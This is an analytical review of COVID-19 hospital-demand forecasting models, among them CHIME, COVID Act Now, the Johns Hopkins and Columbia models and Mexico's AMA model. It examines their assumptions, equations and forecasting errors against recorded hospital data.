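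The model represents policies as a reduction $r_i(t)$ in the contact rate $\beta_i$, which becomes $(1-r_i(t))\,\beta_i$. Users can set a measure's start and end dates, limit it to certain counties, switch it on and off every three weeks, or let its effect fade gradually. In one example, distancing loses 10% of its effect every two weeks. An initial 60% cut in contact would shrink to 54% after two weeks and about 49% after four. With an $R_0$ of 2.5, $R$ would rise from 1.0 to 1.15 and then nearly 1.3, so an epidemic that was just under control would begin to grow again without any change in the rules.

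CDC's *Hospitalization Forecasts* (2020) noted in June that the group assumed the remaining measures would be less effective once stay-at-home orders ended. Even a partial loss of distancing may raise contact considerably. If an order had cut contact by 60% and people afterwards kept it 40% below normal, contact would rise from 40% to 60% of its normal level, an increase of half. Columbia's single 10% rise is small by comparison, and by June Columbia assumed rises of 5% a week for only two weeks.

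The hospital program draws the number of admissions at random from each day's infections, after a delay. It then draws ICU patients from the admissions and ventilated patients from the ICU patients, and calculates occupancy by keeping each patient in a bed for a set number of days. The group first used the same risks everywhere and later adjusted them for the ages of each county's residents. However, the forecasts it sent to the CDC in June still used one hospitalization share for all states.

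Lemaitre and colleagues acknowledge that real patients follow more varied paths than this single sequence. They also note that the model leaves out infection from people without symptoms and differences in contact between age groups, so it can represent a measure such as shielding the elderly only as a general cut in transmission. The program calculates deaths directly from infections, whether or not a bed is free, so it leaves out the extra deaths from bed shortages that Branas and colleagues set out to estimate.

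### California and Utah

California and two federal departments helped pay for the pipeline, according to the preprint by Lemaitre, Grantz and colleagues (2020). The California Department of Public Health's *Data Model Book* (2020), dated 13 April, reports the state's results from 1,000 simulations with an $R_0$ between 2 and 3 and measures from 20 March. The simulations assume a hospitalization share of 10%, with 32% of hospital patients going to the ICU and 15% of ICU patients on ventilators. The ventilator figure is very hard to reconcile with the 85% in IHME's April paper.

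On 27 March, California's hospitals held 5,027 confirmed or suspected COVID-19 patients, close to the model's median of 5,233. By 12 April the number of patients had barely changed, at 5,048, but the model's median had risen to 10,711. A wrong hospitalization share is unlikely to explain the gap, because it would have made the forecast wrong by a similar proportion from the start. Infections kept growing in the model when in reality they had more or less stopped growing. The model's users had assumed how much the state's measures would reduce contact, and this version did not correct that assumption when hospitals held fewer patients than forecast.

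Based on early modelling, state leaders had been preparing for 50,000 patients beyond licensed hospital capacity by the end of April, with hospitals to take 30,000 and other sites 20,000. By 13 April, hospitals had postponed so many operations that the state thought they could take at least 40,000, and it turned its attention from new sites to outbreaks in nursing homes. It kept the target of 50,000 and now expected the peak in the second half of May or later. But two weeks of level occupancy could also have meant that no such peak was coming, a possibility the document does not discuss. According to Stanford, California later built a tool that combined the Johns Hopkins estimates with those of several other groups instead of relying on one or two models.

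*Coordinated Strategy for a Model-Based Decision Support Tool for Coronavirus Disease* (Meredith, Grantz and colleagues, 2021) describes how a University of Utah team used the model to compare social distancing with widespread testing and isolation. The team sent the results to state and hospital leaders on 23 March 2020. The leaders met the next day and agreed to aim for South Korean levels of testing, which a large laboratory in Salt Lake City made possible. By 22 June, Utah had 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people, compared with 3.7 nationally. Meredith and colleagues, several of whom built the model, say they can't tell how much their work contributed.

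Utah had four modelling groups, and from 8 April they met every week to compare assumptions. The university team assumed that 10% of infected people went to hospital and stayed 11.5 days. Intermountain Healthcare, the state's largest hospital system, assumed 2.5% and 7 days. With a steady 1,000 infections a day, patients would occupy 1,150 beds under the university's assumptions and 175 under Intermountain's. The two groups were much closer on intensive care. The university assumed that 15% of its 100 daily admissions went to the ICU, and Intermountain assumed 38% of its 25, which comes to 15 and about 10 patients a day. Intermountain's admission share is closer to the figure for Britain's first wave, when about 3% of infected people went to hospital. The groups began to publish an average of their forecasts, which was easier for officials to use, but an average of 1,150 and 175 would have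 been a poor estimate of bed demand.

### How much a county figure could tell a hospital

The California document gives a projected peak for each of the state's 58 counties. For Los Angeles County, the median is 10,946 hospital patients, and the middle half of the simulations runs from 1,869 to 43,196. For the whole state, the median is 43,828 and the middle half runs from 7,506 to 156,151. Los Angeles has about a quarter of California's people and a quarter of the projected patients, so its figure is little more than the state's figure scaled by population. A hospital manager who saw only the county's median might easily have assumed that it reflected local conditions.

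The Columbia model uses more local information than the Johns Hopkins model because it fits each county's own cases and deaths. But in a county with only a handful of cases a week, chance alone can double the count and shift the estimated contact rate. Neither group had hospital data for most counties, so local bed forecasts relied on hospitalization rates from the state, the nation or the medical literature.

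Counties are also awkward units for modeling hospital care, because ambulances cross county lines every day. Branas and colleagues compared each county's patients with only that county's beds. Their model therefore counts suburban patients who could get a bed in the city as deaths in the suburbs, and it underestimates how many patients the city's hospitals would receive. So the projected number of counties that run short of beds is probably less reliable than the general areas where those counties cluster.

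One of those areas was a group of counties in Colorado with large ski resorts. Branas and colleagues suspected that winter visitors had brought the virus there before the public warnings began. Across the country, the few rural counties that ran short did so sooner than the urban ones. If contact fell by half and hospitals did the least, rural counties ran short after 14 days on average, compared with 18.5 for urban ones. Projected deaths in all these rural counties totaled only 31, too few to notice in a state forecast, but their hospitals had very few critical care beds and little time to arrange transfers.

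## Public planning tools: CHIME and COVID Act Now

The Johns Hopkins pipeline let officials set their own assumptions, but only through a configuration file for a chain of four programs. In mid-March 2020, two groups put much simpler models on public websites. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, released CHIME (COVID-19 Hospital Impact Model for Epidemics), a calculator into which hospitals enter their own numbers. Days later, volunteers launched COVID Act Now, a map showing when each American state would run out of hospital beds.

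### What a CHIME user enters

Penn Medicine's *Announcing CHIME* (2020) presents CHIME as a tool for building best- and worst-case scenarios. Code for Philly, whose volunteers helped write the tool, reported that it had visitors from more than 150 countries. Health Catalyst and the Cleveland Clinic built their own versions, which the American Hospital Association's *A Compendium of Models that Predict the Spread of COVID-19* (2020) listed alongside the original. Researchers also applied CHIME to Mexico City.

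CHIME runs an SIR model in one-day steps, assumes that fixed shares of new infections will need hospitalization, intensive care and ventilation, and calculates occupancy from average lengths of stay. The table shows the inputs for two of Penn's own runs. The first is from Penn Medicine's *Explore CHIME Parameters* (2020), and the second is from *Locally Informed Simulation to Predict Hospital Capacity Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues, 2020).

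| Input | Run from 14 March | Run from 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Regional population | 3,600,000 | 4,119,405 |
| Market share (share of the region's patients who come to these hospitals) | 15% | 15% |
| Current COVID-19 inpatients | 2 | 13 |
| Doubling time of infections | 6 days, later 4 | 6 days; 2 and 10 in other scenarios |
| Cut in contact | 0% | Not modelled separately |
| Infected people who need hospital | 2.5% | 2.5% |
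| Hospital patients who need the ICU | 30% | 16% |
| Hospital stay | 8 days | 12 days |
| ICU stay | 16 days | 8 days |

With a steady 100 admissions a day, the first set of inputs fills 30 × 16 = 480 ICU beds and the second fills 16 × 8 = 128. The same team published both within about two weeks. CHIME's default ICU stay was 9 days, based on about 4,000 earlier Penn patients with respiratory failure, according to Code for Philly's *Model Parameters*. But the median ICU stay for COVID-19 patients at one large New York hospital was 23 days.

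### From inpatients to infections, and from doubling time to β

CHIME estimates the number of infected people in the region from the patients already in hospital. If $H$ is the number of current inpatients, $m$ the market share and $h$ the share of infected people who need hospital, then

$$I = \frac{H}{m\,h}$$

Penn's 13 inpatients on 23 March therefore imply 13 / (0.15 × 0.025), or about 3,470 infections, when the region had 157 known ones.

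Both shares, $m$ and $h$, cancel out of the early forecast. The region has about $\beta I$ new infections a day, and CHIME multiplies them by $m$ and $h$ to get the hospital's admissions, which leaves $\beta H$. A user who enters 5% for $h$ instead of 2.5% halves the estimated infections but hardly changes the forecast for the next few weeks. The peak roughly doubles, though, because by then the forecast depends on how many people in the region can still catch the virus. In the first weeks, CHIME's forecast is close to compound interest on the current number of inpatients, so a hospital with two patients gets a 50% higher forecast if a third arrives.

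The interest rate comes from the doubling time $T_d$. Code for Philly's *The Model* gives the contact rate as

$$\beta = 2^{1/T_d} - 1 + \gamma$$

with $\gamma$ equal to 1/14, for 14 infectious days. If infections double every 4 days, they grow by 18.9% a day, $\beta$ is about 0.26, and $R$ is 0.26 × 14, or about 3.6. A user who enters a 30% cut in contact lowers $\beta$ to about 0.18 and $R$ to about 2.6. Infections still grow by 11% a day and double every 6.6 days.

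CHIME's default infectious period of 14 days comes from the CDC's quarantine advice, which is a cautious limit and a poor estimate of how long people infect others. Moghadas and colleagues used 4.6 days, and the Columbia group estimated 3.6. With 5 infectious days, the same 4-day doubling gives an $R$ of 1.9, and a 30% cut in contact lowers it to 1.4. Infections would then multiply about 8-fold over the next 30 days, compared with 24-fold at CHIME's default. The default therefore probably made distancing look much less effective than it was. Users could change it, but they could not have learned from their hospital's data that they should.

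CHIME has no input for the delay between infection and admission, so a cut in contact reduces projected admissions immediately. Penn's analysts knew that the real effect takes a week or more, so they entered a 0% reduction in contact for the week from 14 March. By September, users could enter the date a measure would take effect, according to the American Hospital Association's *COVID-19 Models* (2020).

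The doubling time was hard to choose. The hospital association had suggested 7 to 10 days, while confirmed cases were doubling every 2 to 4. CHIME later added an option to estimate it from the date of a hospital's first COVID-19 patient and the current number of inpatients, which at least tied the forecast to the hospital's own data. *Locally Informed Modeling to Predict Hospital and Intensive Care Unit Capacity* (Fort, Seoane and colleagues, 2020) describes how Ochsner Health in Louisiana adapted CHIME for eight hospitals and worked around the shortage of tests by estimating infections in the New Orleans area from ICU admissions.

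### Three hospitals in Philadelphia

Weissman and colleagues ran CHIME 1,000 times for each doubling time, drawing the other uncertain inputs from ranges in the medical literature and Penn's records. The table shows peak occupancy by COVID-19 patients at Penn's three Philadelphia hospitals, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| | Best case (10 days) | Base case (6 days) | Worst case (2 days) | Existing capacity |
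|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds | 3,131 (908–4,707) | 4,467 (1,738–8,966) | 12,650 (5,072–25,348) | 1,045 |
| ICU beds | 338 (60–576) | 487 (116–1,106) | 1,608 (386–3,596) | 253 |
| Ventilators | 118 (23–327) | 170 (45–632) | 599 (161–2,130) | 183 |
| Days until the peak | 73 | 56 | 20 | |

Capacity here means all the beds, including those that other patients were using, so the real shortages would have been worse.

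According to the abstract, demand would exceed capacity in 31 to 53 days. This is probably the range for the base case, in which demand for hospital beds stays above capacity for 44 days and the chance of running out of ventilators is 50%. It can't be the range from the worst case to the best, because in the worst case the hospitals run out of ventilators after 16 days and demand peaks on day 20.

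Even in the best case, the doubling time of 10 days means an $R$ of 2.0 by CHIME's formula, at which about 80% of the region would eventually catch the virus. The worst case implies an $R$ of 6.8, far above any value in Report 9. Weissman and colleagues used the range of doubling times to represent different degrees of distancing, but each simulation holds its contact rate constant, so none describes a city that brings its epidemic under control. The peaks in the best and base cases also come well after the two to three weeks for which Code for Philly considers CHIME's projections more accurate.

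The base case probably assumed growth that was too slow for those first weeks. Penn's downtown hospitals had 2 COVID-19 patients on 14 March and 13 on 23 March, a doubling about every 3.3 days. These numbers are very small, but Penn's analysts also shortened their doubling time from 6 days to 4 when they reviewed the week from 14 March.

Penn's managers used the results to justify cancelling elective surgery and turning away some transfers from other hospitals before Penn's own hospitals were under strain. They bought ventilators, rationed protective equipment and planned for beds in operating rooms, dialysis units and lobbies. The health system persuaded Pennsylvania to exempt it from a construction ban so that builders could work around the clock to open 119 beds in a new tower in time for the projected surge.

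Most of these decisions didn't depend on which scenario was right. Even in the best case, the chance of running out of ordinary beds was 99.6%, so the model mainly helped managers agree on steps that were expensive and unpopular. The scenario mattered much more for ventilators, because the chance of a shortage was 10% in the best case and 100% in the worst.

Weissman and colleagues also entered similar assumptions into two other public calculators. One projected that infections would peak on day 62, a day earlier than in CHIME, with a peak 25% lower. The other projected a peak on day 116 that was 36% lower than CHIME's. Both calculators include an exposed state, which CHIME lacks, but the inputs didn't match exactly, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from CHIME's simpler structure.

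### Six tools for hospitals

Klein, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Models for Hospital Surge Capacity Planning*, searched for tools like CHIME between May and July 2020. They found 690 records and kept six tools. To qualify, a tool had to work for the population of a single hospital, include a length of stay and consider ventilators. They rejected 37 of the articles they read more closely because the model had no length of stay. They also left out IHME's model, which covered only whole states and countries.

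| Tool | Course of the epidemic | Age groups | Moves between ward and ICU | Days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5V (Cornell) | Fitted shape or user's own curve; one or two waves | Yes | No | 180–360 |
| CAIC-RT (Toronto) | None | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| CHIME (Penn) | SIR model | No | No | 30 |
| Stanford's projection tool | Exponential growth | No | Yes | 34 |
| COVID-19Surge (CDC) | Exponential or uniform | Yes | No | 365 |
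| Northeastern's bed tool | Exponential in stages, or user's own curve | No | Yes | 30 |

Three of the six tools have no age groups, so a retirement town and a university town of the same size get the same forecast unless the user adjusts the admission shares. Four of the six assume that patients spend their whole stay either on a ward or in intensive care. The other two, from Stanford and Northeastern, let patients move between the two but have no age groups.

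CAIC-RT calculates the largest number of new cases a hospital could handle each day with its existing beds, but does not forecast cases. Its inclusion among the six tools is odd, since Klein and colleagues excluded 17 other models for having no epidemic curve. C5V comes out as the most complete tool, as the only one that models a second wave or random lengths of stay. Three of the reviewers had built it, which they did not mention in their statement on conflicts of interest. However, the entries in the table are fairly easy to check, and the reviewers recommend none of the six over the others.

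### COVID Act Now's first maps

COVID Act Now published its first state projections around 20 March. Its founders were three technology workers and a Democratic politician. Later accounts describe its model as an SEIR model fitted to local data, while early critics thought it came entirely from Imperial College. Neither is true of the first version. Henderson (2020), in *Coronavirus*, the assumptions document that one of the founders updated on 26 March, describes a much simpler calculation:

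1. Multiply a state's confirmed cases by 20 to estimate infections.
2. Every four days, multiply the new infections by $R$. Estimate $R$ from the state's case counts, or use 2.4 if there are no data.
3. Send 7.3% of infected people to hospital for four days each.
4. Compare the number of patients with the third of beds normally free, plus emergency beds.

The model took its $R$ of 2.4 from Imperial but assumed a shorter time between one infection and the next. Multiplying infections by 2.4 every four days doubles them every 3.2 days, whereas Imperial's interval of 6.5 days gives a doubling time of about five days. Henderson says the model roughly matches an observed doubling time of four days, but with a four-day interval that would require an $R$ of 2. The faster growth was still reasonable for March, since Pellis and colleagues found almost the same rate in Europe.

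The hospitalization rate was a clearer mistake. Henderson averaged Imperial's rates for each age group, weighted by the age distribution of the US population, to get 7.3%, and applied that rate to everyone infected. But Imperial's rates apply only to people with symptoms, who make up two thirds of infections in Report 9. Correcting for this gives about 4.9%.

The starting number of infections raised projected demand further. Henderson justified multiplying confirmed cases by 20 by saying that about 5% of infected people go to hospital, but that works only if every confirmed case is a hospital patient. A state with 100 confirmed cases would start with 2,000 infections, 146 of them needing a hospital bed, so the model began with more hospital patients than confirmed cases. The assumed four-day hospital stay had the opposite effect, lowering occupancy by about a third at this rate of growth.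 Henderson called it "extremely conservative", since most estimates were near ten days.

### Governors, judges and critics

Officials used the maps within days. The Federalist's *Inaccurate Virus Models Are Panicking Officials Into Ill-Advised Lockdowns* (2020) reports that Clay Jenkins, the chief elected official of Dallas County, showed COVID Act Now's graphs when he ordered residents to stay at home. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, cited COVID Act Now when she warned of more than 7 million cases, 1 million people in hospital and 460,000 deaths if the state did nothing. Those figures don't match the rates in the document of 26 March, which would give about 510,000 hospital patients and at most 150,000 deaths for 7 million cases, even with overloaded hospitals. Either an earlier version had much higher rates or someone made a mistake in passing the numbers to the governor.

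The Federalist, a conservative magazine, compared the first projections with the number of people in hospital:

| State and date | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, 19 March | 190 | 15 |
| Florida, 19 March | 400 | 90 |
| New York, 19 March | about 5,400 | about 750 |
| New York, 23 March | about 13,000 | about 2,500 |
| Georgia, 23 March | 688 | under 300 |

This is a fair test, and the model did badly. The site went up at about the time of the first date, so new restrictions can't explain the gap. The model was wrong about conditions at the time. New York's projected count grew by a factor of 2.4 in four days, exactly as the default $R$ implies, while the actual count more than tripled. The projected growth rate there was, if anything, too low, and the error was in the starting level.

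The magazine also suggests that the founders, who had donated to Democratic campaigns, wanted to frighten officials into shutting down the economy. The donations are weak evidence of this. The magazine makes a stronger case when it cites the assumptions document, which describes the model as "designed to drive fast action, not predict the future". But the website invited readers to share a message that their state was at the "point of no return", which sounds like a prediction.

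OCPA, a conservative think tank in Oklahoma, made a related complaint. Its *States’ COVID-19 responses based on faulty data?* compared the state's 59 hospital patients on 25 March with the 79,717 projected for 2 May if nobody acted. Oklahomans had already been distancing for two weeks, so the "no action" scenario no longer applied. Even with social distancing, the projection was 34,483 patients in late May.

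### The fitted version

COVID Act Now released 21 versions between 19 March and 7 June. In *Looking back on forward-looking COVID models*, Chong, Yoon and colleagues (2022) describe the later SEIR model, which COVID Act Now adapted from one by Alison Hill. They don't date the switch to this model, but they identify the versions of 31 March, 9 April and 14 April as major revisions.

In the later model, 4% of infected people go to hospital after a week, 30% of those patients move to intensive care after another week, and 40% of ICU patients die a week later. Out of 10,000 infections, that makes 400 hospital patients, 120 ICU patients and 48 deaths. The 4% is still based on Imperial's rates, but the group corrected the earlier mistake by adjusting those rates for infections without symptoms and for data from Nevada's hospitals.

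The group fitted seven unknowns for each place to its cases, hospitalizations and deaths by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed counts most probable. In the fitted model, $R$ stays at its starting value until a certain date and then falls over two weeks to a lower one, so the data determined how much contact had already fallen. For the future, the group offered four scenarios: no action, or a cut in contact of 50% ("lax"), 70% ("strict") or 92% (as in Wuhan), each lasting 12 weeks. If $R_0$ is 2.4, a 50% cut leaves $R$ at 1.2 and a 70% cut leaves it at 0.7, so hospitals fill up under the lax scenario but empty under the strict one. Elsewhere, Chong and colleagues list a projection of current trends instead of the Wuhan scenario, presumably because the site replaced one with the other.

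Researchers tested four of the spring versions of COVID Act Now's model against California's data and found that it overestimated hospitalizations by 25% to 100% and deaths by 70% to 170%. They attributed this partly to underestimating how well stay-at-home orders would work. One of the researchers was COVID Act Now's chief operating officer and two were advisers, so they had little reason to exaggerate the errors. By September, the site rated each state and county on five indicators of current risk, which are much easier to get right than a forecast of the number of hospital patients two months ahead.

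### Who is responsible for a contact assumption

The percentage cut in social contact affects a CHIME forecast more than almost any other input. If infections start out doubling every 4 days, they multiply about 180-fold in 30 days when the user enters 0%, 24-fold at 30%, and less than 3-fold at 60%. Penn supplied the equations and the default values, but a hospital that enters 30% is making its own prediction of how much people in its city will reduce contact. Wong (2020), in *Pandemic Surge Models in the Time of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus-2*, compared CHIME with IHME's model and CAIC-RT and noted that only CHIME let users set the mitigation themselves.

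Letting users set the reduction in social contact makes sense, because staff at a hospital in Philadelphia know more about local rules, and whether people follow them, than a modelling group in Seattle does. But few hospital managers had any way to convert what they saw locally into a percentage. CHIME's documentation referred them to the estimates in Report 9, which were themselves assumptions, so a hospital in Ohio could easily use Imperial's assumption for Britain as if it were a local estimate.

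The control also makes it easy to pick a forecast first and then choose the setting that produces it. Kunzelman (2020) reports in *Politics mixes with science as states turn to virus models* that some officials cited the most dire forecasts when they ordered people to stay at home, while others used optimistic ones to argue for loosening restrictions. Health officials in Washington, D.C., said they did not trust IHME's updated model and preferred a far more pessimistic one from the University of Pennsylvania, presumably CHIME. To judge that choice, residents would have needed to know how large a reduction in contact the forecast assumed and who had chosen that figure, neither of which they could learn from Penn's name on the tool.

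Klein and colleagues warn against treating the result of one scenario as a forecast, and recommend running several. This helps only if one of the scenarios matches what happens, and probably none of Penn's three did. Code for Philly suggested that hospitals running CHIME every day keep their inputs in a spreadsheet. A hospital that did so could check a month later whether it had misjudged the doubling time, the length of stay or the share of patients who would go to neighbouring hospitals.

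COVID Act Now's staff set the size of each reduction in contact, and officials chose only which curve to show. Whitmer and Jenkins were deciding whether to impose restrictions, so it was reasonable for them to show what might happen without any. But the "no action" curve couldn't be used to estimate how many beds Michigan should prepare, since that depended on how residents would respond to the order.

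## Mexico's AMA model: Bayesian fitting to hospital cases and deaths

AMA modeled hospital bed demand in Mexican cities using confirmed cases and daily deaths. Mexico tested few people outside its hospitals, so most confirmed cases were patients who had just arrived at one. This made infections very hard to track, but it gave forecasters a fairly direct count of hospital arrivals. In the United States, by contrast, case counts rose whenever testing expanded. Three mathematicians in the COVID-19 response group of CONACYT, Mexico's national science council, built AMA: Marcos Capistrán, Antonio Capella and Andrés Christen. They eventually ran it for more than 70 metropolitan areas and all 32 states.

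### From infection to intensive care

Capistrán, Capella and Christen (2021), in *Forecasting hospital demand in metropolitan areas during the current COVID-19 pandemic*, describe an SEIRD model in which most of the detail concerns hospital patients:

1. After the exposed state, a share $f$ of infected people become ill enough to go to a hospital ($I^S$). The others have mild symptoms or none ($I^A$) and recover.
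2. Hospitals admit a share $g$ of the people who come to them ($H^1$) and send the rest home to recover in isolation.
3. After some days, a share $h$ of the admitted patients need intensive care or help with breathing ($U^1$). The others recover on the ward ($H^2$).
4. The ICU patients later enter a critical state ($U^2$), after which a share $i$ of them die and the rest go back to a ward to recover ($H^3$).

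In a plain SEIR model, people leave each state at a constant rate. In a hospital, this means a patient who arrived this morning is as likely to leave tomorrow as one who has been there for two weeks. If the average stay is 10 days, the model implies that 18% of patients leave within two days and 14% stay longer than 20, far more variation than is typical in most wards.

AMA avoids this by splitting a state into a chain of sub-compartments that patients pass through in order. With $m$ sub-compartments and an average stay of $L$ days, patients leave each one at rate $m/L$, and the share still in hospital after $t$ days is

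$$P(t) = e^{-mt/L}\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{(mt/L)^j}{j!}$$

Statisticians call this pattern of stays an Erlang distribution. With five sub-compartments averaging two days each, the average stay is still 10 days, but only 0.4% of patients leave within two days and 3% stay longer than 20.

With steady admissions, both versions predict the same number of occupied beds. But if admissions have been doubling every three days and have just reached 10 a day, a constant exit rate gives about 30 occupied beds and the chain of five gives about 37. With a constant exit rate, too many of the newest patients leave early, and they make up most of the patients in a growing epidemic.

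### The population the virus can reach

People in AMA catch the virus at the daily rate

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta_A I^A + \beta_S I^S}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_S$ are the contact rates of people with mild and severe infections. Hospital patients and people isolating at home infect nobody. The unusual part is the denominator. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective population size, the number of people the outbreak can currently reach, and it equals $\omega N$, a share $\omega$ of the city's population $N$. Capistrán and colleagues reason that a lockdown breaks a city into clusters of people who rarely meet, so that the virus circulates in some clusters and never gets to others. When restrictions ease, the clusters reconnect and $N_{\text{eff}}$ grows.

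Suppose a city of a million people has an $\omega$ of 0.1, so the virus can reach 100,000 people, and 60,000 of them have already caught it. If $R$ was 2 at the start, it is now 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the outbreak is shrinking. If families then start visiting each other again and $\omega$ rises to 0.2, the virus can reach 200,000 people, 140,000 of whom are susceptible. $R$ rises to 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and a second wave begins, even though nobody in the original clusters has changed their behaviour.

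The size of the reachable population is hard to estimate because hospital data reflect only the product $N_{\text{eff}} \times f \times g$. The table shows two hypothetical versions of the same city.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People the virus can reach ($N_{\text{eff}}$) | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Share ill enough to go to a hospital ($f$) | 5% | 40% |
| Share of those people admitted ($g$) | 4% | 2% |
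| Most people who could be admitted | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If the virus spreads through both populations at the same pace, hospitals admit the same number of patients every day in both versions, and about the same number die. No one could tell from hospital records which version is true, even though four times as many people may catch the virus in version A. Records of admissions and outpatients provide an estimate of $g$, so the modeller only has to determine $\omega \times f$.

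An antibody survey can separate $\omega$ from $f$. Mexico's National Public Health Institute ran one between August and November 2020. Its preliminary results showed that 25% of the population had been infected, according to *Mexico's Response to COVID-19*, a review by Sánchez-Talanquer, González-Pier and colleagues for the WHO's Independent Panel. Capistrán and colleagues estimated $\omega \times f$ at close to 0.05 for Mexico City and Cancún. If a quarter of the people in those cities had also been infected, $f$ would be roughly 0.2.

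### Fitting the model to cases and deaths

The team fixed the shares $f$, $g$, $h$ and $i$ and the average time in each state. It used the data to estimate the number of people in $E$, $I^A$ and $I^S$ on the first day, the contact rates, and the values of $\omega$. The contact rate switches from one value to another on dates called breakpoints. Every city has a breakpoint on 22 March, which the team gives as the start of the national lockdown, and Mexico City has another in early April.

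The priors are loose. Each new contact rate can easily be several times higher or lower than the one before, and the prior for $\omega$ is nearly flat between 0 and 1. But each value of $\omega$ must be larger than the last, so the model's reachable population can only grow.

For any set of parameters, the model gives an expected number of admissions and deaths each day. The team assumed that hospitals would record 85% of these cases and 95% of these deaths, and that the recorded numbers would scatter around the expected ones according to a negative binomial distribution. If $\mu$ is the expected count, its variance is

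$$\sigma^2 = \theta_1\mu + \theta_2\mu^2$$

The simpler Poisson distribution has a variance of $\mu$, which is too small for epidemic data. With 100 expected cases, its standard deviation is 10, so a day with 130 cases is rare and pushes the fit towards a higher contact rate. With invented values of 2 for $\theta_1$ and 0.05 for $\theta_2$, the standard deviation is 26, and a day with 130 cases is not unusual.

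The likelihood of a parameter set is the product of these probabilities over all days, for cases and deaths together. The team sampled from the resulting distribution with the t-walk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo program. Such programs move through the possible parameter values and sample most often where the fit is best. The t-walk tunes itself, which is very useful when fitting 70 cities. The published graphs show the median forecast with bands that hold the middle 50% and the middle 80% of the results, so the true value should fall outside the wider band one time in five.

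Mexico's records date each case by the onset of symptoms, and many cases reach the database late, so the last few days always look like a decline. Fitting a model to them would produce a false peak. Before fitting theirs, the team therefore dropped the last 11 days and added four days to each remaining date to approximate the day of arrival at the hospital. With data up to 9 July, the last usable cases are those whose symptoms began around 28 June, and they count as arrivals on 2 July. Capistrán, Capella and Christen had dropped only seven days in the first version of their paper, *Forecasting hospital demand during COVID-19 pandemic outbreaks* (2020).

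### Finding the dates when restrictions eased

Capistrán and colleagues looked for relaxation dates in the data because people do not stop obeying a lockdown on the day the government lifts it, and poorer people often have to go back to work earlier. In a model with constant parameters, $R$ can only fall, because the number of susceptible people only falls. If the $R$ estimated from case counts reaches a minimum and then rises, either the contact rate or the reachable population must have increased. The team set relaxation dates at these minima, at least three weeks apart, and let both $\beta$ and $\omega$ change on those dates.

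For many cities, two dates were enough. One was around 10 May, Mother's Day, when Mexican families traditionally get together. The other was four to eight days after 1 June, when the national lockdown officially ended. Cities such as Cancún needed slightly different dates because tourism reopened.

Estimating the number of dates jointly with the other parameters would have been more principled, but the team had no practical sampler for it. The team reports that moving the dates a little hardly changes the results. A minimum in $R$ becomes visible only after $R$ has started to rise, so the method can project the size of a second wave that has begun but can't warn of one before people start mixing again. The team recommends against assuming constant behaviour for more than about eight weeks.

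### The assumption behind the April forecasts

In April, the model did not yet have these features for second waves. As with IHME's curves, an outbreak's final size is hard to estimate from data collected before the peak, so the team had to choose a value for $\omega \times f$. It set $\omega$ at 1 and $f$ at 0.05 after modelling several countries that had already passed their peaks.

This choice largely determined the forecast. Because the model's contact rate stays constant after 22 March, cases that keep growing through April can peak in early May only if the virus runs short of people to infect. Doubling $\omega \times f$ would have made the projected peak about twice as high and delayed it by roughly one doubling time, with an equally good fit to the data up to that point.

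The June preprint sets $g$ at 4.375%, $h$ at 25% and $i$ at 50%. If the April forecasts used the same values, the model's totals for the Valley of Mexico, the metropolitan area of about 22 million people around Mexico City, could not exceed 48,000 admissions, 12,000 ICU patients and 6,000 deaths. By mid-June, Mexico City proper, which has less than half that population, had officially recorded 5,042 deaths, according to Mexico News Daily's *Have we reached the peak yet?*. The official count was almost certainly far too low.

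Capistrán and colleagues acknowledge that the choice caused controversy but say that later data proved it right. Once most cities had passed a peak, they fixed $f$ at 0.4 and estimated $\omega$, and the most probable values of $\omega \times f$ lay between 0.04 and 0.12. Their April value of 0.05 is near the bottom of that range. At 0.12, a city would have 2.4 times as many patients.

### What the government received

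The team's reports for the government give each metropolitan area a page with the expected date of the peak in confirmed cases and the largest number of hospital and ICU beds that patients would need. The model was still called C3 on 26 April (*Modelo C3*, 2020). Three days later, *Modelo ama* (Capistrán Ocampo, Capella Kort and Christen Gracia, 2020) used the new name and covered 24 areas with more than 50 cases, more than 10 cases per 100,000 people, or more than 800,000 inhabitants.

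The table compares three consecutive reports. Each cell gives the peak number of hospital beds, with the range in brackets, and the date of the peak in cases.

| Area | Report of 29 April | Report of 7 May | Report of 15 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley of Mexico | 9,813 (4,983–15,065), 6 May | 8,178 (5,561–11,336), 8 May | 7,668 (5,824–9,730), 7 May |
| Guadalajara | 93 (38–400), 31 July | 1,682 (952–2,312), 13 June | 1,720 (1,236–2,194), 14 June |
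| Toluca | 537 (208–948), 1 June | 707 (444–955), 28 May | 572 (376–778), 31 May |
| Tijuana | 600 (422–908), 20 April | 773 (612–991), 21 April | 869 (702–1,115), 21 April |

Guadalajara's forecast rose 18-fold in eight days, to four times the top of the earlier range, so a hospital manager there would have been right to ignore the first forecast. The city had few cases in April, and the estimated $R$ was probably close to 1, where a small change determines whether an outbreak dies out or fills the wards.

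Tijuana's estimate is more troubling. It should have stabilized, since all three reports put the city's peak in the past, but it rose by 45% in 16 days. The estimate for Cancún, also supposedly past its peak, rose from 351 beds to 443. Late reports may explain some of this, since the team was still dropping only seven days of data. The estimates could also have risen because cases weren't falling as fast as the model predicted.

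The team was fairly open about such problems. On 15 May, Capistrán Ocampo and colleagues noted that cases in Villahermosa were rising again after two weeks of decline and stability, and that the model did not fit this possible rebound. In Chilpancingo and Oaxaca, intensive care was much busier than local cases could explain, probably because patients were coming from elsewhere in each state. In every report, the team warned that bed numbers depended on length-of-stay values that still needed refining, and that the model did not apply to the country as a whole.

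### What officials said about the peak

Hugo López-Gatell, the deputy health minister, briefed the public on the epidemic every evening. On 3 May he said that about 1,800 COVID-19 patients would be in intensive care in the capital between 11 and 15 May, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico City hospitals to see greatest number of virus cases May 11-15*. The newspaper Palco Quintanarroense reports that he meant the whole metropolitan area and expected infections to peak between 6 and 8 May.

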